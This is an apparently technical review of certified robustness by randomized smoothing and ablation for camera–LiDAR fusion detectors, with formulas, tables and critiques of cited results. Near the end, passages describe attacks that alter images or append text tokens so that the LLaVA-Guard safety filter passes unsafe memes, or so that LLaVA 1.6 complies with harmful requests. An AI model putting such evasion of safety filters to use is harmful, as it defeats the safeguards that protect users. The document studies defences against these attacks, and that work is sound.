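SECOND's detection rate of zero is mostly due to the required confidence of 0.8. At 0.5, its certified rate is 100 per cent for rotations up to 25 degrees and 62.9 per cent at 30 degrees.

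Smoothing also changes how robust the detector is. For turns of up to 20 degrees, the search never pushed the unsmoothed CLOCs' confidence below 0.8, but it did so for the smoothed version in half of the scenes. At 30 degrees the smoothed version did better, keeping its confidence at 0.8 or higher in 31 scenes, compared with 2 for the unsmoothed version. An engineer who only needs to cover small turns may lose robustness in exchange for a certificate.

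### Results for changing distance

For displacement, the car starts 10 metres ahead, and each column gives the maximum distance in the range. The figures are again percentages of 62 scenes.

| Detector | 11 m | 12 m | 13 m | 14 m | 15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon, detection | 64.52 | 61.29 | 51.61 | 41.94 | 27.42 |
| MonoCon, IoU | 41.94 | 1.61 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SECOND, detection | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
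| SECOND, IoU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CLOCs, detection | 67.74 | 66.13 | 64.52 | 62.90 | 61.29 |
| CLOCs, IoU | 79.03 | 51.61 | 48.39 | 48.39 | 48.39 |
| FocalsConv, detection | 54.84 | 4.84 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FocalsConv, IoU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MVX-Net, detection | 100 | 98.39 | 98.39 | 96.77 | 85.48 |
| MVX-Net, IoU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

CLOCs has by far the best certified IoU, and MVX-Net has the best certified detection. FocalsConv, whose confidence stayed high under every rotation, fails in every scene once the range extends to 13 metres. This failure is also real, because the search found a distance in every scene at which the smoothed confidence fell below 0.8.

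Over the full range, the search left 50 scenes intact for CLOCs and 50 for SECOND, so the attack gives no reason to think that either locates the car more reliably. Yet CLOCs has certificates in 30 scenes and SECOND in none. This difference may only reflect that the outputs of CLOCs vary less from one noisy copy to the next.

### What this says about fusion design

CLOCs is the only fusion detector with any IoU certificates, and the only one in which the image can change a box's score but not move the box. In FocalsConv and MVX-Net, image noise can spread out all seven of the box's coordinates. This would favour late fusion, the design CLOCs uses, where position matters most. The evidence is thin, because the three systems also differ in their LiDAR networks and the search found no IoU failures for MVX-Net.

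Rescoring can still change which box the wrapper uses, because the wrapper keeps the most confident box in each copy. If the camera input raises the score of a slightly misplaced candidate above the others in some copies, the coordinates spread out even though no box has moved. This could explain why CLOCs falls behind SECOND at 15 and 20 degrees. At larger angles, rescoring could help by raising the score of the candidate that fits the image. Huang and colleagues offer a related explanation for the displacement results, that the image detector proposes objects the LiDAR detector ignores. In CLOCs, such a proposal only helps if the LiDAR detector has produced at least a low-scoring box in the same place.

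The failure examples support the idea that the sensors complement each other. MonoCon missed the car when a puddle and distant trees had a similar colour, and SECOND missed it when benches or grass were nearby. The fusion detectors handled these scenes fairly well.

To explain FocalsConv's results under displacement, Huang and colleagues suggest that the detector relies heavily on image features and that displacement changes both sensors' data at once. But rotation also changes both, and FocalsConv had the best detection rate under rotation. The difference may be the car's apparent size. Between 10 and 15 metres, the car shrinks by a third in an image only 87 pixels wide, while rotation leaves it about the same size. Deciding between these explanations would require detectors that use the same LiDAR and image networks and differ only in where they combine the two.

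## Certifying against changed pixels, changed points and mixed inputs

Gaussian smoothing works poorly against disturbances that completely change a few pixels or points, such as a sticker or laser interference. A wrapper can instead delete random parts of the input rather than add noise. The certificate then holds up to a certain number of changed pixels or points, rather than up to a certain distance from the original input.

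### Voting on what is left

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, developed this method for image classifiers. The wrapper keeps $k$ randomly chosen pixels out of $n$, deletes the others and runs the base classifier on what remains. It repeats this many times and returns the label with the most votes. If an attacker alters $r$ pixels, the chance that a sample contains none of them is

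$$\rho = \binom{n-r}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

A sample that contains none of the altered pixels is the same with and without the attack, so the classifier gives it the same label. The attack can change the votes of only the remaining samples, a share of $1-\rho$. A label with a vote share above $0.5 + (1-\rho)$ therefore keeps its majority, whatever the attacker puts in the $r$ pixels.

Keeping fewer pixels raises $\rho$ but gives the classifier less information. On MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, accuracy was about 32 per cent with 5 pixels kept and 97 per cent with 45. With 45 kept, the median certificate covered 8 changed pixels. For 8 changed pixels $\rho$ is 0.62, so the winning digit needs 88 per cent of the votes to be certified. On ImageNet photographs, the median certificate covered 16 changed pixels.

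The base classifier must distinguish deleted pixels from black ones. Levine and Feizi store each grey value $s$ as the pair $(s, 1-s)$ and each deleted pixel as $(0,0)$, which no grey value produces. Another method published at about the same time replaced some pixels with random values, so the network couldn't distinguish them from the original pixels. That method's median certificates covered 4 pixels on MNIST and 1 on ImageNet.

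### One sample from each sensor

*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to several inputs by drawing a separate random sample from each. One of its test systems combines a camera image with a LiDAR depth image. *MMCert* appeared the year before *COMMIT*, so Huang and colleagues' claim to the first certificate for sensor fusion holds only for object detectors and physical movements.

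Suppose input $i$ has $n_i$ elements, the wrapper keeps $k_i$ of them and the attacker alters $r_i$. Because the draws are independent, the chances of missing the altered elements multiply:

$$\rho = \prod_i \binom{n_i-r_i}{k_i}\Big/\binom{n_i}{k_i}.$$

Let $p_A$ be the vote share of the winning label and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. In the worst case, every sample that contains an altered element switches. The winner then loses at most $1-\rho$ and the runner-up gains at most $1-\rho$, so the certificate requires

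$$p_A - (1-\rho) \;\ge\; p_B + (1-\rho), \quad\text{or}\quad p_A - p_B \ge 2(1-\rho).$$

The published theorem also contains two rounding terms, which are negligible here.

In the road test, the network decides for every pixel whether it shows drivable road. The colour image and the depth image each have 375 × 1,242 = 465,750 pixels, and the wrapper keeps 9,000 colour pixels and 1,000 depth pixels. With ten altered pixels in each image, a sample misses all the colour changes with probability 0.823 and all the depth changes with probability 0.979. Together these give $\rho = 0.805$ and a required margin of 0.39.

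| Pixels changed in each image | Chance of missing them all | Required margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.979 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.897 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.805 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 0.648 | 0.70 |
| 31 | 0.511 | 0.98 |

The margin is at most 1, which it reaches when every sample gives the same label. At 32 changed pixels in each image, the required margin exceeds 1 and nothing can be certified, however good the network is. The limit is therefore 31 pixels, which on a car 10 metres ahead in a KITTI image correspond to a square patch less than 8 centimetres wide.

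The guarantee allows more changed pixels in one image if fewer change in the other. A changed colour pixel uses up about nine times as much of the guarantee as a changed depth pixel, because the wrapper keeps nine times as many colour pixels. The limit is 35 colour pixels if the depth image is unchanged, or 322 depth pixels if the colour image is unchanged.

This also explains an experiment in which Wang and colleagues kept 10,000 pixels but divided them differently between the two images. When the attacker could change equally many pixels in both, the division hardly mattered, since $\rho$ depends almost entirely on the total kept. When the attacker could change more depth pixels, keeping fewer depth pixels worked better. For example, with 10 changed colour pixels and 40 changed depth pixels, an even split requires a margin of 0.83, while keeping 9,000 colour pixels and 1,000 depth pixels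 requires only 0.49.

### What 100 samples can prove

Wang and colleagues compared their method with randomized ablation applied to both inputs as one long list. They used 100 samples per input, allowed an error of 0.1 per cent and trained the networks on inputs with at least 95 per cent of the elements deleted. The road data came from KITTI, with 231 scenes for training and 58 for testing. *MMCert* plots the road results for up to 25 changed colour pixels, and its method outperforms randomized ablation for every combination of budgets.

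The measure is strict, because it counts every pixel without a certificate as wrong. But an attacker has to use the same few changes against all the output pixels at once, and changes that damage the output for one part of the road may not affect another. *Localized Randomized Smoothing* (2022) uses this by giving each output its own noise pattern, with less noise in the parts of the input that matter most to that output, and then combining the separate certificates under one shared limit on the attacker's changes.

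One hundred samples are few for 465,750 output pixels, because the permitted error of 0.1 per cent applies to all their certificates together. Under the correction that Wang and colleagues use, no pixel can be certified unless the best-supported one passes at an error of 0.001/465,750, or about two in a billion. At that level, the standard confidence interval for 100 unanimous votes guarantees a margin of at least 0.63. This is enough to certify against at most 17 changed pixels in each image, well short of the theoretical limit of 31.

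The effect is easier to see in the second test, which recognises one of seven emotions from video and sound. Each clip has 108 video frames and 79,380 audio samples, of which the wrapper keeps 5 and 1,000. With eight of each altered, the method certified correct answers for more than 40 per cent of the clips, compared with none for randomized ablation. (Eight audio samples last about a third of a millisecond, so this is mostly a guarantee about the video.)

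Randomized ablation could not have certified any clip here, even with a perfect network. It kept 3,000 elements of the combined list, on average 4 video frames and 2,996 audio samples. The chance that these include none of the 16 altered elements is 0.54, so the winning label needs a vote share of 0.96. Even if all 100 votes agree, the lower bound on that share is only 0.933 at the permitted error. With about 170 votes, the method could have certified clips on which the votes were unanimous.

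The separate draws still have an advantage because they need a margin of only 0.78, which 99 votes out of 100 are enough to prove. Most of this advantage comes from keeping a third as many audio samples. The separate draws also always include five video frames, whereas about 1.6 per cent of the ablation samples contain none.

With ten frames and ten audio samples altered, the certified share for MMCert also drops to zero. The chance of missing them all is

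$$\rho = \binom{98}{5}\Big/\binom{108}{5} \times \binom{79{,}370}{1{,}000}\Big/\binom{79{,}380}{1{,}000} = 0.609 \times 0.881 = 0.537,$$

so the required margin is 0.93. After dividing the permitted error among the seven emotions, 100 unanimous votes prove that the winner's share is at least $(0.001/7)^{1/100} = 0.915$ and that the runner-up's is at most 0.085. This is a margin of 0.83. Even if one knew that the runner-up's share was exactly zero, the margin would be only 0.915. The drop to zero is therefore a result of the sample size and provides no evidence that the network fails at ten frames. With 237 unanimous votes, a clip could pass. At twelve frames the required margin exceeds 1, and more samples no longer help.

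### Points that appear or vanish

Pixels can only change, but LiDAR points can also appear and disappear. The overlap argument covers added and removed points, and gives better conditions for them than for altered elements.

If an attacker deletes elements, every sample of the reduced input was already a possible sample of the original. In the worst case, all the samples that are no longer possible were votes for the winner. The required margin is then $1-\rho$, half of that for altered elements. If the attacker adds elements, the original samples remain possible but become a smaller share of all samples. Call that share $\rho_+$. In the worst case all the new samples are votes for the runner-up, which gives

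$$\rho_+\,(p_A - p_B) \ge 1 - \rho_+, \quad\text{or}\quad p_A - p_B \ge \frac{1}{\rho_+} - 1.$$

For ten video frames and ten audio samples, the required margins are 0.46 for deletion, 0.78 for addition and 0.93 for alteration. Wang and colleagues' certified shares fall as the required margin rises, from more than 60 per cent for deletion to more than 40 per cent for addition and none for alteration.

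*PointGuard* (2021) classifies a single point cloud with modified, added or deleted points by taking votes over random samples. *PointCert* (2023) gives deterministic certificates for the same task. It uses a hash function to divide the cloud into fixed groups, each with one vote. An added or deleted point affects only its own group, so *PointCert* can count the votes that might change and needs no confidence level.

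Such methods can cover few changes compared with the number attacks need. *Less Is More* (2025) reports an attack on point-cloud classifiers that always succeeded while moving fewer than 50 points on average. To certify an object of 1,024 points against 50 altered ones, a voting method would have to recognise it from at most 13 points, because with more, $\rho$ falls below one half.

Injected points pose a similar problem. The survey by Li and colleagues describes an attack with false LiDAR returns that compromised all eight perception algorithms tested, including camera–LiDAR fusion. If an attacker injects 200 points into a scan of 20,000 and the wrapper keeps 60, the required margin is 0.82. On average, the wrapper then keeps only three points from a car that had 1,000.

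A limit on the number of changed points is also useless when nearly all the points move a little. *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (2025) makes this objection to both PointGuard and PointCert. The turning car is one example. Methods that add noise handle small movements, and methods that delete elements handle large changes to a few of them, but real disturbances often include both.

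### Two valid certificates that fail together

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that certifying one input against small movements and the other against a few replacements does not guarantee robustness to both changes at once, even when the noise in the two inputs is independent.

Their argument uses the likelihood ratio of each noisy copy, which is the copy's probability after the attack divided by its probability before. For a given vote share, the worst base classifier gives the certified label to the copies with the lowest ratios, because the attack makes these rarer. With two independent inputs, a copy's ratio is the product of its ratios for the two inputs. The worst classifier therefore applies one threshold to the product, and no pair of separate thresholds can select the same set of copies.

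In their counterexample, one input is a symbol with two possible values and the other is a number with Gaussian noise. The symbol's two values have likelihood ratios of 1 and $M$, with $M \gg 1$. These ratios are impossible as printed, because likelihood ratios must average 1 over the original distribution, but the argument works if the smaller one is below 1.

In this example, the original input is the symbol *a* and the number 0. The wrapper swaps the symbol for *b* in 20 per cent of copies and adds standard normal noise to the number. The attacker may change the symbol to *b* and raise the number by 1. Changing the symbol gives probability ratios, attacked to original, of 1/4 for *a* and 4 for *b*. The base classifier answers "car" if the symbol is *a* and the number is below 2.80, or if the symbol is *b* and the number is below 0.03.

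| Attack | Guaranteed by a separate certificate | Actual share of "car" votes |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| Symbol only | 60% | 61% |
| Number only | 61% | 80% |
| Both | – | 33% |

Both certificates are correct. "Car" keeps its majority under either change alone but loses it when both occur together. The classifier tolerates a large number as long as the symbol is *a*, so changing the symbol removes that tolerance. A fusion detector might behave the same way if it ignored a poor camera image whenever the LiDAR data were clear.

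### A joint certificate for an image and a text

The remedy is to find the single threshold for the combined ratio. Let $p_1(z_1)$ be the probability of the noisy symbol or text $z_1$ before the attack, $p_1'(z_1)$ its probability afterwards, and $\gamma_1(z_1)$ the ratio of the two. Suppose the attacker also moves the image by a distance $r$, and the image noise has standard deviation $\sigma$. For a threshold $t$, define

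$$u(z_1) = \frac{r}{2\sigma} + \frac{\sigma}{r}\big(\log t - \log\gamma_1(z_1)\big).$$

The certificate of Delattre and colleagues first finds the $t$ that reproduces the observed vote share $v$, and then computes the lowest share that can remain after the attack:

$$\sum_{z_1} p_1(z_1)\,\Phi\big(u(z_1)\big) = v, \qquad v' \ge \sum_{z_1} p_1'(z_1)\,\Phi\big(u(z_1) - r/\sigma\big).$$

In the example, $t$ is about 2.5 and the second sum is about 0.33, so the classifier in the table is essentially the worst one possible. If the text does not change, every $\gamma_1$ is 1 and the result is the ordinary formula for Gaussian smoothing. With text noise alone, many copies often have exactly the same ratio, so no threshold may match the observed vote share. The Gaussian noise breaks these ties, so a simple numerical search can find the one value of $t$ that fits.

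The wrapper estimates a safe lower limit for $v$ from 10,000 copies, computes $v'$ for every permitted change to the text and keeps the lowest result. This calculation adds less than a second per example because the ratio depends only on how many words differ, not on which ones. The whole certificate takes about 500 seconds on an H100 GPU, compared with 156 for an image-only certificate, because the wrapper evaluates several text budgets.

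Delattre and colleagues tested it on LLaVA-Guard, a model that labels combinations of text and image as safe or unsafe. They collected 400 memes whose text and image the model considered safe separately but unsafe together. The attacker may alter the image and append tokens (words or parts of words) to the text to make the model label the meme safe. The table averages the certified budgets over 100 memes for which at least one method had a certificate, so it overstates the average for all 400.

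| Smoothing | Image distance | Appended tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Joint | 3.76 | 3.07 |

The joint image distance applies with one appended token, not three. At a distance of 0.5 with three appended tokens, the method certified 38 per cent of the memes when the image noise was 0.5 and 36 per cent when it was 1.0. With five or more tokens, it certified almost none. If the attacker may replace tokens anywhere in the text, the average budget falls to 0.33 tokens, compared with 1.02 for text-only smoothing. This is partly due to the task, since changing "love" to "hate" can reverse a meme's meaning.

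The image distances look large because the filter uses a very low threshold. It reports a meme as unsafe if more than 0.0046 per cent of the noisy copies, or about 1 in 22,000, are classified as unsafe. With image noise of 1.0 and half the copies classified as unsafe, this threshold gives a certified distance of 3.91, whereas a majority vote would give zero. A very low threshold may suit a filter for which false alarms are better than misses. A detector that reports the median position of a car cannot use such a low threshold, so these distances don't show what a fusion system could achieve.

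Delattre and colleagues also tried MMCert-style sampling on about 100 memes that LLaVA-Guard labelled unsafe when it saw them in full. The average share of "unsafe" votes fell to 12 per cent when the wrapper kept half of the text tokens and image patches, and to 1.8 per cent when it kept 5 per cent of them. They report that no meme passed the certification threshold at any of the four sampling rates. The comparison is uneven because that threshold can't have been the 0.0046 per cent used for their own method. If every meme had been below 0.0046 per cent, the average could not have been 12 per cent.

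The conclusion probably still holds after the correction. If the wrapper keeps half of the elements, one altered element appears in half of the samples and could change all of those votes, far more than 12 per cent. At the lowest rate, one altered element could change 5 per cent of the votes, still more than the 1.8 per cent available. An average meme would have no certificate even at the lower threshold, although some memes with a higher vote share might.

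Sampling fails here because the meaning depends on a few words and a few details of the picture. If the model needs three particular elements and the wrapper keeps each with probability one half, all three are present in only one sample in eight. Keeping the whole image and a fifth of the text didn't help, and neither did keeping the whole text and a fifth of the image.

### From memes to cars

The evidence for a nearby car is much more redundant than that in a meme. In a KITTI image, a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high covers about 14,000 pixels at a distance of 10 metres. MMCert's road settings would keep about 270 of these in the colour image and 30 in the depth image, which may well be enough to recognise the car. At 50 metres, about 11 colour pixels and one depth pixel would remain. Sampling would therefore work best for close objects, which are also the most urgent to detect.

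The overlap argument applies to a detector's confidence as well as to labels. An attack can change the share of samples above any confidence level by at most $1-\rho$, so the median confidence under attack is at least the $\rho - 0.5$ quantile without the attack. For ten changed pixels in each image, this is the 30.5th percentile, almost the same as for a Gaussian shift of half a standard deviation.

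Noise and deletion can also be combined. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) adds noise only to a randomly selected part of the input, and Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CertTA*, certify network-traffic classifiers against altered packet lengths and delays together with inserted dummy packets. For a fusion system, suppose the wrapper deletes random LiDAR points and adds Gaussian noise to everything it keeps. Let $\rho$ be the chance of missing every point that changes drastically, and let $D$ be the shift of all the other data in standard deviations of noise. The same reasoning as in the joint certificate gives

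$$v' \ge \rho\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\Big(\frac{v-(1-\rho)}{\rho}\Big) - D\right).$$

This formula could help with the turning car, where no Gaussian certificate can cover the jump in a return when a laser beam slips off the bodywork. The few jumps would count towards $\rho$ and the small movements of the other returns towards $D$. If the wrapper keeps 5 per cent of the points and two returns jump, $\rho$ is about 0.9. For $D = 0.5$, the lower limit on the smoothed confidence is then the 23.5th percentile, compared with the 30.9th if no returns jump. There can be at most 13 jumps, and the detector would have to locate the car from about 50 of its 1,000 points.

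No experiment has tested such a combination on a fusion detector. Wang and colleagues used depth images instead of point clouds and labelled pixels instead of drawing boxes. Delattre and colleagues name multi-sensor fusion as a possible application, but they tested only on the memes, a second collection of image–text pairs, and census data, for which they used a simple classifier.

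## Keeping the smoothed system accurate and fast enough

Smoothing works only if the detector still finds the car in very noisy copies of the input and the vehicle can process enough copies before the traffic changes. A detector trained on clean data usually misses the car in these copies, and processing them one after another takes too long.

### What noise does to a detector

At a noise level of 0.25, a typical LiDAR point moves by about 25 centimetres along each axis. MVX-Net divides space into cells of 20 by 20 by 40 centimetres, so only about 5 per cent of points stay in their original cell, and the flat side of a car becomes a thick cloud of points. The noise also misaligns the LiDAR points with the camera image. At KITTI's full resolution, a point 10 metres away that moves 25 centimetres sideways shifts by 18 pixels in the image, so MVX-Net attaches image features from the wrong spot.

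A network trained only on clean data has not learned to handle noisy inputs. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) report results for classifiers at a noise level of 0.5. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, smoothing an ordinary classifier gave a certified correct label for 8.4 per cent of images, fewer than random guessing would get right. Training with noise raised the figure to 63.4 per cent on CIFAR-10, and from 0.4 to 56.5 per cent on ImageNet.

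### Training with noise or removing it first

To train with noise, the engineer adds fresh noise to every training example at the level the wrapper will use and leaves the correct answer unchanged. Huang and colleagues trained two versions of each detector this way, one at a noise level of 0.25 and one at 0.5.

The alternative is to leave the detector unchanged and first remove the noise from each copy with a denoising network. Salman and colleagues introduced this method, called denoised smoothing, for classifiers in 2020. Chiang and colleagues applied it to YOLOv3, which greatly improved the smoothed detector's accuracy but still left it much less accurate than the original.

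Someone still has to train the denoiser, as *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) points out. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues avoided this by using an existing diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to turn noise into pictures in many small steps. Each step $t$ corresponds to a known amount of noise, so the wrapper picks the step that matches its own noise level:

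$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t},$$

where $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. For $\sigma = 0.5$, in the model's own units, this is the step with $\alpha_t = 0.8$. The wrapper multiplies the noisy image by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ and asks the model for the clean image in a single step. Going through all the remaining steps would multiply the cost of every copy. *Beyond Classification* (2025) extends the evaluation of this method to other tasks, noise levels and attacks.

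LiDAR data are harder to clean. *A Survey of Deep Learning-based Point Cloud Denoising* (2025) lists many denoising networks, including PointCleanNet, which removes noise and outliers from dense point clouds. But a distant car produces only a few points, which give a denoiser little surface to recover. The smoothing theorem requires points to be matched before the noise is added, but the denoiser may delete or reorder them freely afterwards.

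The closest comparison of the two remedies for point clouds is in *PointCert*, which splits the cloud into groups instead of adding noise. With 10,000 points and 400 groups, the classifier receives about 25 points at a time, so its inputs are similarly unfamiliar. Retraining the classifier on these small groups gave the best certified accuracy. Keeping the original classifier but adding a network that fills in the missing points came second, and using the original classifier alone came last. The completion network worked better when its training also rewarded shapes that the classifier labelled correctly. A customer who can only query the classifier can still train the network this way by first training a copy that imitates the classifier's answers.

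Huang and colleagues retrained their detectors, so it's unclear how well CLOCs would work with a separate denoiser for each sensor. Errors in the denoised camera and LiDAR inputs could leave them slightly misaligned, even if each looked good by itself.

### How much of the method is still post-hoc

Huang and colleagues call smoothing a "post-processing protocol", which is accurate for the theorem, since it holds for any detector. But a useful certificate usually requires training the detector with noise, and Lin and colleagues argue that this weakens the claim that smoothing is a post-hoc defence.

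The objection matters in practice because retraining changes the weights, so a manufacturer can't simply carry over the road tests of the original detector. Retraining also requires the training data, which a supplier may not share. The certified rates in *COMMIT* are therefore evidence about detectors retrained for smoothing, but not about how smoothing would affect a finished detector taken from a car.

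A denoiser is closer to a true wrapper, since the detector's weights stay the same and a customer can add it without the supplier's help. The vehicle must still run the denoiser on every noisy copy of the input, and the combined system needs new tests. For a fusion system already in use, it seems sensible to try a denoiser first and retrain only if the certified rate is too low.

### Doubling the noise

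More noise extends the certified range only if the detector remains accurate enough on the noisier inputs. For classifiers, the certified distance is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(v)$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level and $v$ is the vote share. Noise of 0.25 and a vote share of 97.7 per cent give a distance of $0.25 \times 2 = 0.5$. If doubling the noise lowers the share to 84.1 per cent, the distance stays at $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$ and the classifier is less reliable.

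Huang and colleagues repeated the rotation test with noise of 0.5. The table gives the percentage of the 62 scenes that were certified for rotations of up to 10 and up to 25 degrees in either direction. It leaves out rows in which every figure is zero.

| Detector and property | 10°, noise 0.25 | 10°, noise 0.5 | 25°, noise 0.25 | 25°, noise 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon, detection | 75.81 | 58.06 | 75.81 | 45.16 |
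| CLOCs, detection | 88.71 | 87.10 | 50.00 | 79.03 |
| FocalsConv, detection | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| MVX-Net, detection | 51.61 | 100 | 50.00 | 100 |
| SECOND, IoU | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CLOCs, IoU | 100 | 96.77 | 67.74 | 91.93 |

As expected, CLOCs loses a little on small turns and gains a lot on large ones. SECOND loses all its IoU certificates, although the search found no bad angles up to 25 degrees with the higher noise. This suggests that its boxes stay roughly in place but vary too much between copies to certify. If so, this variation may partly explain why SECOND had no IoU certificates when the car's distance varied, because that test used only noise of 0.5.

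Some of these figures conflict with others in the same work. The main results for noise of 0.25 show MVX-Net with detection certificates in practically every scene, but the appendix gives the same numbers, including the impossible 99.71 per cent, for noise of 0.5. For noise of 0.25, the appendix reports certificates in about half the scenes. If the appendix is right, MVX-Net has no advantage over CLOCs in detection at 30 degrees, where both reach 50 per cent. Another table, covering 15 of the scenes, shows no IoU certificates for SECOND at any angle, apparently with noise of 0.25. For CLOCs at 30 degrees, the certified IoU figures are identical at both noise levels, and one of them is higher than at 25 degrees, which can't be right because the larger range contains the smaller one.

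The tables also don't show how much noise lowers the detectors' scores in undisturbed scenes. They list a score of 100 per cent for every detector at both levels, but these scores appear to be for the detectors without smoothing. The drop in ImageNet accuracy that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter found at higher noise is a better guide.

### Eight hours per scene and five seconds per decision

If one run of the detector takes 50 milliseconds, the 600,000 runs per scene in the rotation test would take 8.3 hours one after another, and the 500,000 in the displacement test would take 6.9 hours. Testing one detector on all 62 scenes of each kind would take about 40 days.

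This happens before the vehicle is on the road, and because the runs are independent, 40 processors would finish in a day. Finer intervals seem to add little. When Huang and colleagues used 600 intervals instead of the usual 200 for turns of up to 10 degrees, the certified rates on 15 scenes stayed the same.

The computing time while driving is harder to avoid. Huang and colleagues describe smoothed inference after deployment as efficient, but they list its overhead as a limitation and estimate that a decision requires around 100 copies. At 50 milliseconds per copy, each decision takes 5 seconds. In that time, a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 69 metres, and a LiDAR completing ten scans per second, a common rate, delivers 50 new scans.

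Parallel hardware can close this gap because the copies can run at the same time. Fifty processors running two copies each would finish in 100 milliseconds and just keep up with the LiDAR. A graphics processor can also run several copies as one batch, which is faster than running them separately if a single copy leaves part of the chip idle. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured this for a model that answers questions about images, using four A100 data-centre processors. Running up to about 50 copies took 1.6 seconds, nearly the same as running one. A hundred copies took 2.8 seconds and a thousand took 38.

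A detector would probably gain less from batching than the language model, because it processes a whole scene at once. The language model produces its answer one word or word fragment at a time, which leaves much of the hardware unused. Copies with deleted points can be much quicker to process. *PointCert* classified all 400 fragments of a point cloud in about half a second, or 1.3 milliseconds each.

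The vehicle could also use fewer copies, but the median then becomes less reliable. Cutting the number of copies from 100 to 25 raises the chance that the median falls below the true 40th percentile from 3 to 15 per cent.

### Certifying with fewer copies

Seferis and colleagues also studied how much certified range is lost when the certificate itself uses fewer samples. For classifiers that usually win their votes clearly, they estimate that the average certified distance with $n$ copies, compared with infinitely many, is

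$$\frac{R(n)}{R(\infty)} \approx 1 - 1.64\,\frac{z}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $z$ depends on the permitted error and is 3.29 for an error of 0.1 per cent. This gives 46 per cent for 100 copies, 83 per cent for 1,000 and 95 per cent for 10,000.

The formula was tested on LLaVA 1.6, a model that takes an image and a text. An attacker alters the image to make the model comply with a harmful request. The wrapper makes noisy copies of the image, a second language model labels the answer to each copy harmful or harmless, and the wrapper takes the majority label. With 100 copies, the certified distance was about 60 per cent of that with 1,000 copies and half of that with 10,000. The share of requests certified at a given distance was also lower with 100 copies, by about 10 per cent compared with 1,000 copies and 15 per cent compared with 10,000.

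The paper describes the loss from using 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples as minimal, which is a generous description of losing half the distance. An earlier paper, *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (Seferis, Kollias and Cheng, 2024), makes a more moderate claim, reporting a loss of about 20 per cent for 10 to 100 times fewer samples on image classifiers.

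Using 100 copies per interval would reduce the work for the turning car to 60,000 runs, or 50 minutes. The largest shift the wrapper can certify would drop from 2.35 to 1.34 standard deviations of the noise. For a shift of 0.5 standard deviations, the certified confidence would be the 15th smallest of 100 values instead of the 254th smallest of 1,000. Scenes where the detector is confident in nearly every copy would still pass.

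Easy intervals need even fewer copies. At a shift of 0.5, the detection property holds if at least 69.15 per cent of all possible copies have a confidence of 0.8 or more. Testing 26 copies is enough if they all reach 0.8, because the chance of this happening when the true share is below 69.15 per cent is at most $0.6915^{26} = 0.00007$, within the allowance of 0.00008 per interval. A scene in which every interval passes this way would take 15,600 runs, or 13 minutes.

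The engineer must choose the stopping rule beforehand, because repeatedly adding copies until an interval passes makes a false certificate more likely. Some statistical methods are designed for checking the result as samples arrive. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, one by Voracek (2024) cut the time per CIFAR-10 image from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds with almost the same certified accuracy. It would save less time on the IoU property, because certifying that property requires enough copies to measure how widely the box coordinates spread.

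### Replacing the copies with a formula

Lin and colleagues go further and try to calculate the effect of noise from a single run. Their method, Laplace-bridged smoothing, treats the network as a feature extractor $\phi$ followed by a final layer with weights $W$. It assumes that the features respond to noise $\varepsilon$ along a straight line:

$$W\phi(x+\varepsilon) \approx W\phi(x) + WJ\varepsilon,$$

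where $J$ contains the derivatives of the features with respect to the input. The class scores then follow a normal distribution, whose spread can be computed directly. The method adds some uncertainty about the final weights and converts the result into a Dirichlet distribution, which describes random sets of class probabilities. It draws 100,000 samples from this distribution, which is very fast because the network doesn't run again, and counts how often the predicted class comes first. The ordinary smoothing formula turns that count into a certified distance.

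On a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices, this cut the time per image for a 110-layer network from 91.8 to 2.8 seconds. On a Raspberry Pi 4, it cut the time for a smaller network from 690.9 to 1.4 seconds, a factor of 494. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with noise of 0.5, run on an A100 GPU. The middle columns show the percentage of images that were labeled correctly and certified up to each distance.

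| Method | Distance 0 | Distance 0.5 | Distance 1 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, ordinary training | 8.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 9.8 |
| Sampling, training with noise | 63.4 | 41.4 | 21.8 | 9.8 |
| Laplace-bridged, ordinary training | 85.4 | 81.1 | 75.2 | 0.7 |

The paper suggests that the first and last rows describe the same classifier, but if they do, they can't both be right. The first row comes from running the network on 100,000 noisy copies, and the correct label won a clear majority for only 8.4 per cent of images. In the last row, Laplace-bridged smoothing reports a majority for 85.4 per cent. The vote over noisy copies defines the smoothed classifier, so for about three quarters of the images the new method appears to certify a majority that doesn't exist.

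The straight-line assumption is the likely cause. It is reasonable for very small changes, but noise of 0.5 moves a CIFAR-10 image by a distance of about 28. The paper proves a bound on the error from going from the normal to the Dirichlet distribution, but not on the error from treating the network as a straight line. Another sign of a problem is that the method did slightly worse on networks trained with noise, since such training greatly helps real smoothing. The timings are impressive, but these certificates don't have the guarantee of ordinary smoothing.

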